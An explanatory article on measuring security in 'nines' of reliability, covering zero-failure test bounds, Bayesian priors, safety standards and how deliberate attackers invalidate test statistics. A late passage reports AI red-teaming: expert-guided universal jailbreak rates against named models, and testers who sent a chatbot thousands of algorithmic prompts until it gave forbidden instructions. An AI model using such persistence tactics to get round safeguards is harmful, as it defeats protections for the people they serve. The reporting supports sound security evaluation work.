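# Nines of security: how much reliability can be claimed for a system that attackers have failed to break

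## What a nine of reliability measures

Engineers often state how dependable a system is by counting the nines in its success rate. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, one that works 99.99% of the time has four, and each additional nine means one-tenth as many failures. This figure is easiest to interpret when failures are accidental, such as a disk wearing out or a power line coming down. In computer security, attackers cause many of the failures deliberately.

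Suppose a company pays specialists to attack its payment system for a month, and every attack fails. If the company then calls the system "99.99% secure", it is using the form of a reliability figure but leaving out most of what would give the figure meaning, including what the remaining 0.01% is a share of.

### The unit

If p is the probability of failure, the number of nines is

n = −log₁₀(p)

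so a failure probability of 0.001 is three nines, and n nines correspond to a failure probability of 10⁻ⁿ. The number need not be whole. Halving the failure probability adds log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, which puts 99.95% at 3.3 nines.

| Nines | Success rate | Failure probability | Downtime per year, if the nines refer to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | 36.5 days |
| 2 | 99% | 0.01 | 3.65 days |
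| 3 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 53 minutes |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.00001 | 5.3 minutes |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 32 seconds |

Nines were already a common measure of service uptime and material purity when the mathematician Terence Tao, in *Nines of safety* (2021), proposed them as a general unit for the chance of avoiding a very bad outcome, such as death, an accident or an illness. Tao objects that percentages hide important differences at the safe end of the scale. In an exercise from *Nines of Reliability*, a page of an AI safety textbook, going from 62% to 63% reliability adds 0.012 nines, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301. The second step adds about 25 times as much because it removes half of all remaining failures. Tao also rounds every figure to a tenth of a nine because, he argues, the underlying probabilities are never known more precisely than that,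 which is a reason to doubt the second decimal in a claim of "4.37 nines".

Nines don't measure how bad a failure would be. The software engineer Jacob Kaplan-Moss compares a 1% chance of a breach that puts a firm out of business with a 50% chance of a day-long outage, and notes that a standard risk chart labels both "medium". Nines distinguish the two risks better, with 2.0 for the breach and 0.3 for the outage, but the firm facing the breach may still be in more trouble despite its higher score.

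### Availability, reliability and failure on demand

The same number of nines can describe at least three properties. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the source of the standard vocabulary, defines availability as readiness for correct service and reliability as continuity of correct service. Availability is usually measured as the share of time, such as a year, that the system was up. Reliability over a period is the probability that the system gets through the whole period without failing. The probability of failure on demand suits equipment that spends most of its life waiting, such as an airbag or an emergency shutdown valve, because what matters is whether it works when needed.

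A system that is repaired quickly can have high availability but low reliability. A server that crashes once an hour on average and restarts in 0.36 seconds loses 8,760 × 0.36 seconds a year, or just under 53 minutes, which gives it four nines of availability. A server that fails once a year on average and stays down for the same 53 minutes has identical availability. But if the failures arrive at random, the second server has about a 99.7% chance of running through any given day without interruption, while the first has less than one chance in ten billion. The difference hardly matters to someone loading web pages, but it is critical for a patient on a ventilator.

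This matters for security because faster repair raises availability but does little for a secret that has already leaked. Avižienis and colleagues treat security as a composite of confidentiality (no unauthorized disclosure), integrity (no unauthorized alteration) and availability for authorized use. Restoring service restores only availability. A thief can copy a customer database without causing any downtime, so the operator's availability for that year may still be 100%. The operator can replace stolen passwords, which limits further damage, but cannot make a stolen medical record confidential again.

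Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, recognize the conflict between availability and security. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook for these engineers, compares two faults in an application that stores contacts. In one, profile pictures sometimes fail to load. In the other, the application shows one user's private contacts to another user. The chapter advises that taking the whole service down would be appropriate for the second fault while engineers find the cause and clean up. This would give up nines of availability to protect confidentiality, so uptime is not a proxy for security, and protecting security can even lower it.

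### The denominator

The meaning of a number of nines depends on what is measured, such as time or requests. Measured by time, a target of 99.99% allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Google rarely measures availability this way, because a service spread over the whole world is nearly always up somewhere. It counts requests instead, so a service that handles 2.5 million requests in a day meets a target of 99.99% if no more than 250 of them fail.

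In security, the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Geer (2015) reports Jardine's argument that online crime can appear to be getting worse in absolute counts but improving when the same counts are expressed as a proportion. Similarly, a four-digit PIN has four nines of reliability against one random guess, but none against an attacker who can try all 10,000 combinations.

Moving from one denominator to another takes a short calculation. Let p be the probability of failure in a single exposure, and suppose that exposures are independent and equally risky. The probability of surviving one exposure is 1 − p. The probability of surviving k of them is (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

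1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When k × p is small, this is close to k × p, so k exposures reduce the number of nines by about log₁₀(k). Converting a daily figure to a yearly one subtracts log₁₀(365), or about 2.6 nines, as in Tao's conversion table.

A system with four nines per request (p = 0.0001) that receives ten requests a day handles k = 3,650 requests in a year. The chance of at least one failure in that year is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 31%, which is about half a nine per year. At a hundred requests a day, the chance rises to 97%, which is close to zero nines per year. To have four nines per year at ten requests a day, the system would need about 7.6 nines per request.

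The engineer's essay *Five Nine Problems* gives a real example. Its author wrote code that failed only when an input's checksum, a 16-bit number computed from the data, was zero. That is one input in 65,536, or 4.8 nines of correctness. Code review and limited testing with random inputs both missed the fault, which appeared within an hour of deployment. At eighteen requests a second, the average wait for such an input is about an hour.

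The formula is accurate only if its two assumptions hold. In Tao's example of a case where independence fails, some workers always perform a task flawlessly and the rest always fail. If one worker in ten is untrained, a randomly chosen worker has one nine of reliability on the first attempt and still has one nine over a hundred attempts, because the only uncertainty is which worker is chosen.

The assumption that every run carries equal risk can also fail. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program with a 16-bit counter that wraps round to zero and spoils the output. The program is certain to work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. Its long-run failure rate is one in 65,536, the same as in the checksum example. But an engineer who had watched the first 65,535 runs would have had good reason to expect the next run to succeed,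 and would have been wrong.

### Nines as requirements

Some industries write nines into their standards. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a band of permitted probabilities for dangerous failures, in which the safety function does not do its job when people depend on it. The standard has one set of bands for functions that act rarely, which a manual from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts at no more than one demand a year, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

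| Level | Rare use: nines per demand | Frequent or continuous use: nines per hour | The same hourly figure, converted to nines per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 6 | about 1 to 2 |
| SIL 2 | 2 to 3 | 6 to 7 | about 2 to 3 |
| SIL 3 | 3 to 4 | 7 to 8 | about 3 to 4 |
| SIL 4 | 4 to 5 | 8 to 9 | about 4 to 5 |

The two middle columns differ by a factor of ten thousand mostly because they use different denominators, not because continuous systems are held to a much stricter standard of safety. The last column converts the hourly figures to yearly ones. A year has 8,760 hours, so the conversion subtracts 3.9 nines, and eight nines per hour become roughly four nines per year.

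Engineers disagree about whether such numbers apply to software at all, because a program doesn't wear out as a bearing does. If it fails in certain circumstances, it will fail every time they recur. Ladkin and Littlewood, as described by their critics Daniels and Tudor, answer that the uncertainty is in when the triggering input will arrive. Daniels and Tudor reply that the odds change with the program's internal state and surroundings, and cite the aviation software standard DO-178C, which warns against inferring a failure rate from the level to which a program was developed. Ladkin and Littlewood seem right that uncertainty about inputs is enough to make a probability meaningful. But that probability depends on where the inputs come from, and an attacker is a very different source from an ordinary customer.

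IEC 61508 mostly does not cover attacks. Its third edition, which the 61508 Association expects in early 2027, will replace the 2010 edition. In the scope of part 5, on which voting closed in November 2026, IEC (2026) states that the document sets no requirements for "malevolent action arising from a security risk" outside the analysis of hazards and risks, and refers readers to separate security standards. A SIL 4 rating is therefore a requirement about ordinary dangerous failures and should not be read as four nines against sabotage. Avižienis and colleagues had already cautioned in 2004 that the probability theory needed to evaluate a system against deliberate attacks either did not exist or was not widely accepted.

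### What a security claim has to specify

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. A breach is an event in which the system violates its security requirements, whether or not anyone notices. A system can have a vulnerability for ten years without a breach. A breach can also go unnoticed for that long, so when nines express the probability of a security failure, "failure" must mean the breach itself rather than its discovery.

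A reliability figure for security also needs a threat model, a statement of who the attackers are, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. The threat model serves the same purpose as the operating conditions in a machine's rating. A pump's rating for clean water doesn't apply to seawater. Similarly, if a payment system holds against casual teenage attackers, that doesn't yet give it a figure for attacks by a foreign intelligence service. More generally, Avižienis and colleagues require a specification to give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures "for specified classes of faults and a given use environment".

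The company in the opening example employed a red team, which is a group of people, or now often programs, that attack a system to test it. The team's month of work was a campaign, one sustained attempt in which each step draws on the results of earlier steps. Suppose the team sent a million requests. The company then has a million trials without a failure if it counts requests, which would seem to amply support four nines, but only one trial if it counts campaigns. The customers whose card numbers are at stake care about the campaign count, because they lose the same thing whether the tenth request succeeds or the millionth.

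A failure probability is a property of a system facing a given threat, whereas confidence in that probability depends on the evidence. A statistician who reports "four nines at 95% confidence" means that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, and that the method used would wrongly pass a worse system no more than 5% of the time. Either number can change without the other. In the IEC 61508 guidance that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, a rarely used SIL 3 function needs about 50% more failure-free history to reach 99% confidence than to reach 95%, although the equipment and the target failure probability are the same.

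"99.99% secure" merges the probability of a breach and the confidence in that probability into one number. Some people use it to mean that a breach has a one in ten thousand chance, and others to mean that they are 99.99% sure there will be no breach. They usually don't have a period or an attacker in mind. A checkable claim would be that a campaign by criminals with no inside access and a month to work has at most a one in ten thousand chance of success, and that the evidence supports this at 95% confidence. The company has evidence from only one such campaign, which is too little to support that claim.

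## What tests without a failure can show

Test results are easiest to interpret when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose the payment system from the opening example fails only by accident, and each request has the same small probability p of failing, independently of the others. Real attacks don't satisfy these assumptions, so this is the best case for a tester.

### The zero-failure bound

As with repeated exposures, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. A tester who has seen such a run can therefore ask how large p could be before the luck became implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%:

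(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The zero-failure bound is the highest failure probability, p, that is compatible at 95% confidence with n tests without a failure. Showing that a system meets a target p therefore requires n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) tests without a failure.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, is already close with 20 patients, where it gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons. Eypasch collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending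 on the series, the rule gave an upper limit for that risk of between 0.4% and 12%.

The exact formula is a special case of a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which also handles runs with failures. For x failures in n tests, the upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or fewer failures is 5%. When x is zero, this reduces to the equation above. Statistical software often reports a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, so its upper limit for a run without failures is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n.

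| Nines to be shown | Tests needed, no failures, 95% confidence | Tests needed, no failures, 99% confidence | Tests needed, one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 2 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |
| 5 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 474,385 |

Each extra nine requires ten times as many tests, while raising the confidence level requires comparatively few more. At 95% confidence, n tests without a failure support about log₁₀(n) − 0.5 nines, so a thousand tests support 2.5 nines and a million support 5.5. The payment company could claim 5.5 nines for accidental failures per request. For its single campaign, n is 1 and the upper bound on the failure probability p is 0.95, or 0.02 nines.

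Testing can show four nines per demand for some systems. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its secondary protection system had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this at 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, which engineers can generate in a simulator. The software-based primary system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands.

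### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence in the table means that a system with less than three nines would pass 2,995 tests without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a system that passed has three nines. That probability also depends on how many of the systems that come up for testing are bad, which the calculation leaves out. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes classical confidence as a measure of how severely the test challenges an unreliable system.

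Suppose 1,000 systems each go through 2,995 tests. If 990 of them fall just short of three nines and 10 are perfect, about 50 of the inadequate systems will pass every test by luck, as will the 10 perfect ones. Only about one in six of the systems that pass will then meet the target. If instead 990 are perfect and 10 fall just short, more than 99.9% of the systems that pass will meet the target, even though the confidence level is 95% in both cases.

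The probability that a particular system meets its target depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the tests. Bayesian statisticians express those beliefs as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. They update the prior with the test results to get a posterior, which gives the probability that the system meets its target.

### Even odds of doubling the record

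Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They use Bayesian inference to calculate the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing, assuming the tester has no prior knowledge.

They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate λ. If the tester knew λ, the chance of surviving t hours would be e^(−λt). Since the tester doesn't, Littlewood and Strigini start by giving every value of λ equal weight. The clean run shifts weight towards the low rates, because a program with rate λ had only a probability of e^(−λt₀) of producing it. The posterior density is then t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of survival over all values of λ from zero upwards gives

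∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of survival is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. It has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours and a 99.9% chance of surviving the next hour. N nines over some period require a failure-free run about 10ⁿ times as long as the period. Four nines for a ten-hour flight therefore require 100,000 hours without failure, or more than 11 years.

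This derivation's weak point is its flat prior, which Littlewood and Strigini themselves call rather unrealistic. Another common prior for representing ignorance can't be used when there are no failures, because the resulting posterior isn't a valid probability distribution.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, none of the first 167 patients given a new contrast agent (a substance given before a scan) had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk, and a uniform prior gives almost the same figure. But other priors also meant to express ignorance give limits from 1.8% down to nearly zero. When the data contain no failures, assuming no prior knowledge doesn't determine a single answer, so t₀/(t₀ +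 t) is best treated as a sensible convention.

### A billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini's main example is the requirement that critical systems in civil transport aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the even-odds rule, showing a median time to failure of a billion hours would take a billion hours of running without failure, or about 114,000 years. A different ignorance prior might change that figure somewhat, but it would not make the test practical.

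Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), reached the same conclusion by classical methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They take a target of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour missions, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Ten copies running in parallel would take 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. These are the average waits for one failure, and a statistically sound estimate would need several failures. Butler and Finelli add that budgets for testing such expensive systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

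Testing faster than real time would help if a system received inputs more slowly than they could be tested. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so the mission target is 14.6 nines per input, and if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing runs no faster than real time. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same mission target would take 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli's infeasibility argument therefore applies to fast real-time systems rather than to every system with a 10⁻⁹ target. They also warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an output can take longer than producing it.

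The aviation software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could support one with enough confidence. It relies on good practice and documentation instead. British nuclear guidance at the time capped the reliability that anyone could assume for safety-critical software at four nines per demand, so plant designers had to get any further nines elsewhere.

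### Nines from prior knowledge

A tester who already knows something about the likely failure rate can claim more from the same tests. In the contrast-agent example, the older agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Winkler and colleagues take that rate as the best guess for the new agent and assume a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. With this prior, the 167 patients without a serious reaction lower the upper limit to 0.11%, or 3.0 nines. The rule of three gave 1.7 nines from the same patients and would have needed about 2,700 of them to reach 0.11%. The extra nines depend on the new agent resembling the old one, and are not justified if it is a different sort of chemical.

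If a short test can support a reliability claim only with a strong prior, the test itself may add little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that a program must have a median time to failure of a million hours but can be tested for only a thousand. One prior that leads to the required conclusion gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before any testing starts. A thousand hours without a failure raise this to the required 50%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior, which somebody has to justify.

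One possible justification is the record of the development method. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the assessor starts with no opinion about it, the chance that the next system will also succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes in ten attempts give the next system a 92% chance of success, which is barely more than one nine. Even that figure holds only if the new system is similar to the previous ten, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Mathematical proofs about a design can also support a prior, though they introduce further doubts. Some complex products are extremely reliable, but people generally know this only because many copies have run for years, and that evidence comes too late to help decide whether to switch on the first copy.

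An assessor who is unsure of the prior and uses the pessimistic 95% limit to be safe can end up understating a risk. Winkler and colleagues show this with the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the test's false-positive rate. With that limit, the calculation gives Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000. Assuming more false positives made the disorder seem less likely. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such limits compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5%.

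### Taking the worst case

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, applies the caution to the final claim rather than to an input. It also doesn't require a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Hardly anyone has evidence that detailed. Zhao and colleagues require only a partial belief that an assessor could defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit such a belief, and the method finds the one that gives the claim the least support after the test results are in.

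Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the quality of the design and the checks on it, that a system has at least four nines. The assessor wants to claim three nines with 95% confidence. The worst prior that fits this belief puts the 90% at a failure probability of exactly 0.0001, and the other 10% just above 0.001, where an inadequate system has its best chance of slipping through. After n clean tests, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the confidence in three nines as

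0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

Here the probability that the system is good reaches 95% after about 830 tests, compared with 2,995 in the table. The table's 95% means something different, but people use both to make the same decision.

The saving depends heavily on the prior belief. An assessor who is only 50% sure of four nines needs about 3,270 tests, slightly more than with no prior. The saving also depends on how far the claim is from the prior belief. An assessor who is 90% sure of a failure probability below 0.0001, and wants to claim one below 0.00011, needs about 75,000 clean tests, compared with 27,000 under the classical formula. This is because, in the worst-case prior, the remaining 10% of the probability is on systems so close to the good ones that tests can hardly distinguish them. So this method works best for an assessor with good grounds to expect a system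 much better than the requirement.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a complete prior can add to a reliability claim without anyone noticing. In their example, a uniform prior requires 4,602 demands without a failure to claim a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. They then kept only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate, and took the worst case consistent with those probabilities. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. The difference, about one nine's worth of evidence, had come from the shape of the prior within those ranges, which nobody had justified.

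### Four assumptions

All of these results, classical and Bayesian, assume that the tests resemble real use, that the trials are independent, that somebody notices every failure, and that the system stays the same.

A test without failures bounds the failure rate only for the mix of inputs in the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Conditions can also change with the date. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The formula t₀/(t₀ + t) would then have given it a 99.93% chance of getting through the next day, when it was certain to fail. Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours across copies. A million copies running for an hour each make a million hours, but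 none of them would run long enough to reveal a fault that takes two hours to appear.

Tests are not independent when one test's outcome predicts the next. Inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together, so a system whose inputs change gradually may avoid the fault for a long time and then fail repeatedly. Salako and Zhao consider the extreme case where every test repeats the outcome of the first, as with Tao's workers who always succeed or always fail. A system that is worse than four nines could then pass every test with a probability of up to 0.9999, however many tests are run.

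Even a slight suspicion that test outcomes are correlated can mean that further clean tests eventually lower confidence in a system. When Salako and Zhao gave their assessors a 5% prior belief that successive outcomes were positively correlated, worst-case confidence rose as clean tests accumulated, peaked and then fell towards zero. A good but imperfect system should eventually fail if the tests are independent, so an extremely long clean run starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. Preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker when the assessor has reason to think the system might have no faults, since that would also explain a very long clean run.

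If the test catches a known fraction d of failures at random, a clean run bounds d × p rather than p, so the limit on p becomes about 3/(d × n). Catching only half of all failures lowers the reliability we can claim by 0.3 nines, and catching only a tenth lowers it by one nine. If the test can't detect a certain kind of failure, a clean run puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

A log that records a failure without its details can also make software look dangerously better than it is, even under a deliberately cautious reading. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this for a safety monitor in a self-driving car, whose log might record that the monitor made a mistake but not whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene.

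### Why a repair restarts the count

The assumption that the system stays the same is the hardest to keep, because people fix the faults they find. Suppose a program fails on test 2,900 out of a planned 2,995 and an engineer corrects the fault. Daniels and Tudor would start again from zero, because the earlier results belong to a different program, unless someone can justify why the change leaves the old data valid. The underlying reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. A long run without failures after the repair seems to be the only way to gain confidence that this hasn't happened. Later repairs also tend to improve the program less than earlier ones.

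Test results remain valid after a failure if nobody repairs the system. The last column of the table shows that 4,742 tests with one failure support three nines as well as 2,995 with none. But few owners of a critical system would leave a known fault in place to keep the results valid.

Starting from zero after a repair discards the failure along with the successes. Littlewood and Wright argued in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume that the repair made no difference. In their calculations, as reproduced by Salako and Muhammad (2025), with the uniform prior and the claim about 46 demands, keeping one failure on the record raises the number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229. Restarting would require at most 9,204 in total, even if the failure came on the last of the first 4,602 tests.

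That ordering depends on the prior. In one of Salako and Muhammad's worst-case calculations, a claim that requires 46,861 demands without a failure requires 52,320 with one. If the failure came at demand 30,000, restarting would bring the total to 76,861, so restarting is much stricter here. Keeping the record also credits the repaired program with tests that the old version passed, and a bad repair would invalidate those results. An assessor can avoid both problems by restarting the count with a less favorable prior, since the same team's work has now failed once.

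## Why an attacker changes the calculation

The zero-failure bound assumes that tests resemble real use, and an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. The argument has four steps:

1. A run of n tests without a failure limits the share of failing inputs, counting each input by how often the tests would pick it.
2. That share equals the probability of failure in use only if users pick inputs in the same way.
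3. An attacker picks inputs because they seem likely to fail.
4. The clean run therefore puts no limit on the attacker's chance of success.

How far Step 3 holds depends on the attacker. Someone who types in random passwords differs little from a random test, while someone who has studied the system for a year differs a great deal. The argument concludes only that a long clean run can't show how a system would fare against someone looking for its flaws, not that the system is weak. *Securing Systems through Software Reliability Engineering* (Daughtrey, 2017) draws the same line between people who run into defects by accident, the traditional subject of reliability analysis, and people who go looking for them.

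Some breaches are accidents, such as when a billing program sends one customer's invoice to another. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, expect ordinary reliability methods to handle such cases. Intentional breaches are harder to handle with these methods.

### One input in a billion

Suppose the payment system gives each transaction a nine-digit number, and a programming mistake makes it approve any transaction with one particular number, out of a billion possible, without checking the account. If the numbers are random, the system has nine nines of reliability. At 10,000 transactions a day, the bad number will come up once in 274 years on average. A million random tests have one chance in a thousand of finding it.

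How quickly an attacker finds the number depends on what they can learn. An attacker with no information who tries the numbers in order needs 500 million attempts on average. If each rejection reveals whether the guess was too high or too low, 30 attempts are always enough, because each one halves the range and 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. An attacker who has read the program needs one attempt. The share of failing inputs is one in a billion in all three cases. Similarly, the checksum fault with 4.8 nines of correctness took about an hour to appear in ordinary traffic, but anyone who had read the code could have triggered it at once.

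Tests of AI models show how much expert guidance can raise an attack's chance of success. Developers add safeguards that make their models refuse dangerous requests. An input that gets a model to comply anyway is a jailbreak, and one that works across many different requests is a universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four leading models. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6.3%) and 385 of the guided ones (77%) were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). Expert guidance made an attack about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The comparison probably understates the gap between attackers and ordinary users, because even the random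 attacks combined documented jailbreak techniques. Neither set of attacks produced a universal jailbreak on the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Drawing test inputs from the mix that attackers use would give a valid bound only if that mix stayed fixed, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that a fixed mix exists. Attackers drop a line of attack once it seems exhausted, and as they learn about a system they invent attacks that neither they nor the owner could have imagined at the start. Accidents also produce inputs that nobody anticipated, and to the owner the two kinds of surprise look much the same. That seems a fair reason to keep using probability for attacks, but it doesn't make the test bound valid.

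### When attackers can try again

Many attackers can fail as often as they like. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts, attempts are independent, and a failed one costs nothing. By the accumulation formula, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep an attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts to 1%, the filter would have to block 99.99% of them, so two nines of reliability against a 100-attempt campaign require four nines per attempt.

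Campaigns can be much longer than that. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the British government's AI Security Institute asking a chatbot for forbidden instructions. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always treats the same input the same way, repeating a blocked input achieves nothing. The attacker has to vary it, and each failure may help them decide what to vary next. The formula therefore overstates the chances of an attacker who mostly repeats the same inputs and understates the chances of one who learns from failures.

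Per-attempt rates matter much more when failure is costly. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the defender notices each failed attempt with probability q and then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

s / (s + (1 − s) × q)

| Share of failed attempts noticed (q) | Chance that the campaign succeeds, if the filter blocks 99% of attempts |
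|---|---|
| 0% | 100%, given unlimited attempts |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

If the defender notices half of all failed attempts, the two-nines filter gives 1.7 nines per campaign. People who disagree about whether a 99% filter is useful may be assuming different values of q, the fraction of failed attempts that the defender notices.

A cash machine that keeps a card after three wrong PINs limits how often a thief can guess. If PINs are random, a thief with one stolen card has three chances in 10,000, so the customer has 3.5 nines of security. But a gang with 1,000 stolen cards has a 26% chance of getting into at least one account, so the bank has only 0.6 nines against the gang. A lockout limits guesses only on the card or account it locks, so an attacker who can return with another card or under another name gets a new set of guesses.

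Attackers can also practise where nobody is watching. Littlewood and colleagues point out that an attacker may learn about a system offline, or by using an entirely different system. A burglar, for example, can buy the same model of lock and practise on it at home without setting off the owner's alarm. A defender who counts on noticing failed attempts therefore needs some reason to think attackers can't practise this way.

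An accidental failure recurs only when its rare input happens to come up again, but an attacker who has found a failing input can reuse it immediately. In the one-in-a-billion example, once an attacker finds the failing input, the system still has nine nines against random numbers but none against that attacker until somebody fixes the mistake. Littlewood and colleagues therefore expect breaches to come in clusters. The number of breaches in a year then depends on both how hard the flaw was to find and how often the attacker chose to use it.

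### Effort in place of time

Time is a poor measure of exposure to attack, because a system that nobody attacks can run for decades without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring the attacker's effort instead, as a proxy for factors such as money, elapsed time, and the attacker's skill and experience. Effort also applies to attacks that don't depend on how long the system has run. An insider who plants a flaw during development does nearly all the work before the system exists. A bribe takes almost no time, and its chance of success depends on its size.

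Let E be the effort to breach, meaning what an attacker spends before the first success through a particular vulnerability. E is uncertain, so it has a probability distribution. Littlewood and colleagues define the security function as

R(e) = P(E > e)

Let R(e) be the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. The number of nines against such an attack is −log₁₀(1 − R(e)), which falls as e rises. A system might have four nines against a day's work, two against a month's and almost none against a year's, so a number of nines is incomplete without the level of effort.

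The security hazard rate is

h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

where f is the probability density of E. Roughly, the hazard is the chance that the next small unit of effort succeeds, given that everything so far has failed. If the hazard is a constant λ, then R(e) = e^(−λe), which has the same form as the survival formula for a program with a constant failure rate. The calculations for hours without a failure would then carry over, with effort in place of time. Much depends, therefore, on whether the hazard really is constant.

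An attacker's chance of success per unit of effort may fall as the attack continues, because sensible attackers start with whatever seems most likely to work for the least effort. Suppose an attacker has a list of ideas that each take a day to try. The first has a 20% chance of success, and each later idea has half the chance of the one before. The system has a 66% chance of surviving the first five days. Its chance of surviving forever is almost as high, at 65%, because the remaining ideas are very unlikely to work. Littlewood and colleagues ask whether R(e), the probability that a system survives effort e, must approach zero as e grows without limit, and think an attacker could plausibly believe that it doesn't.

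The hazard may also rise, because attackers learn from failure, and an attack that the owner records as a failure can make the next one easier. A simple example is an attacker who tries four-digit PINs without repeating any. The first guess has one chance in 10,000, the guess after 9,000 failures has one in 1,000, and the last is certain to succeed. Littlewood and colleagues note that the attacker could also sell the list of eliminated PINs to someone else, who would then need less effort.

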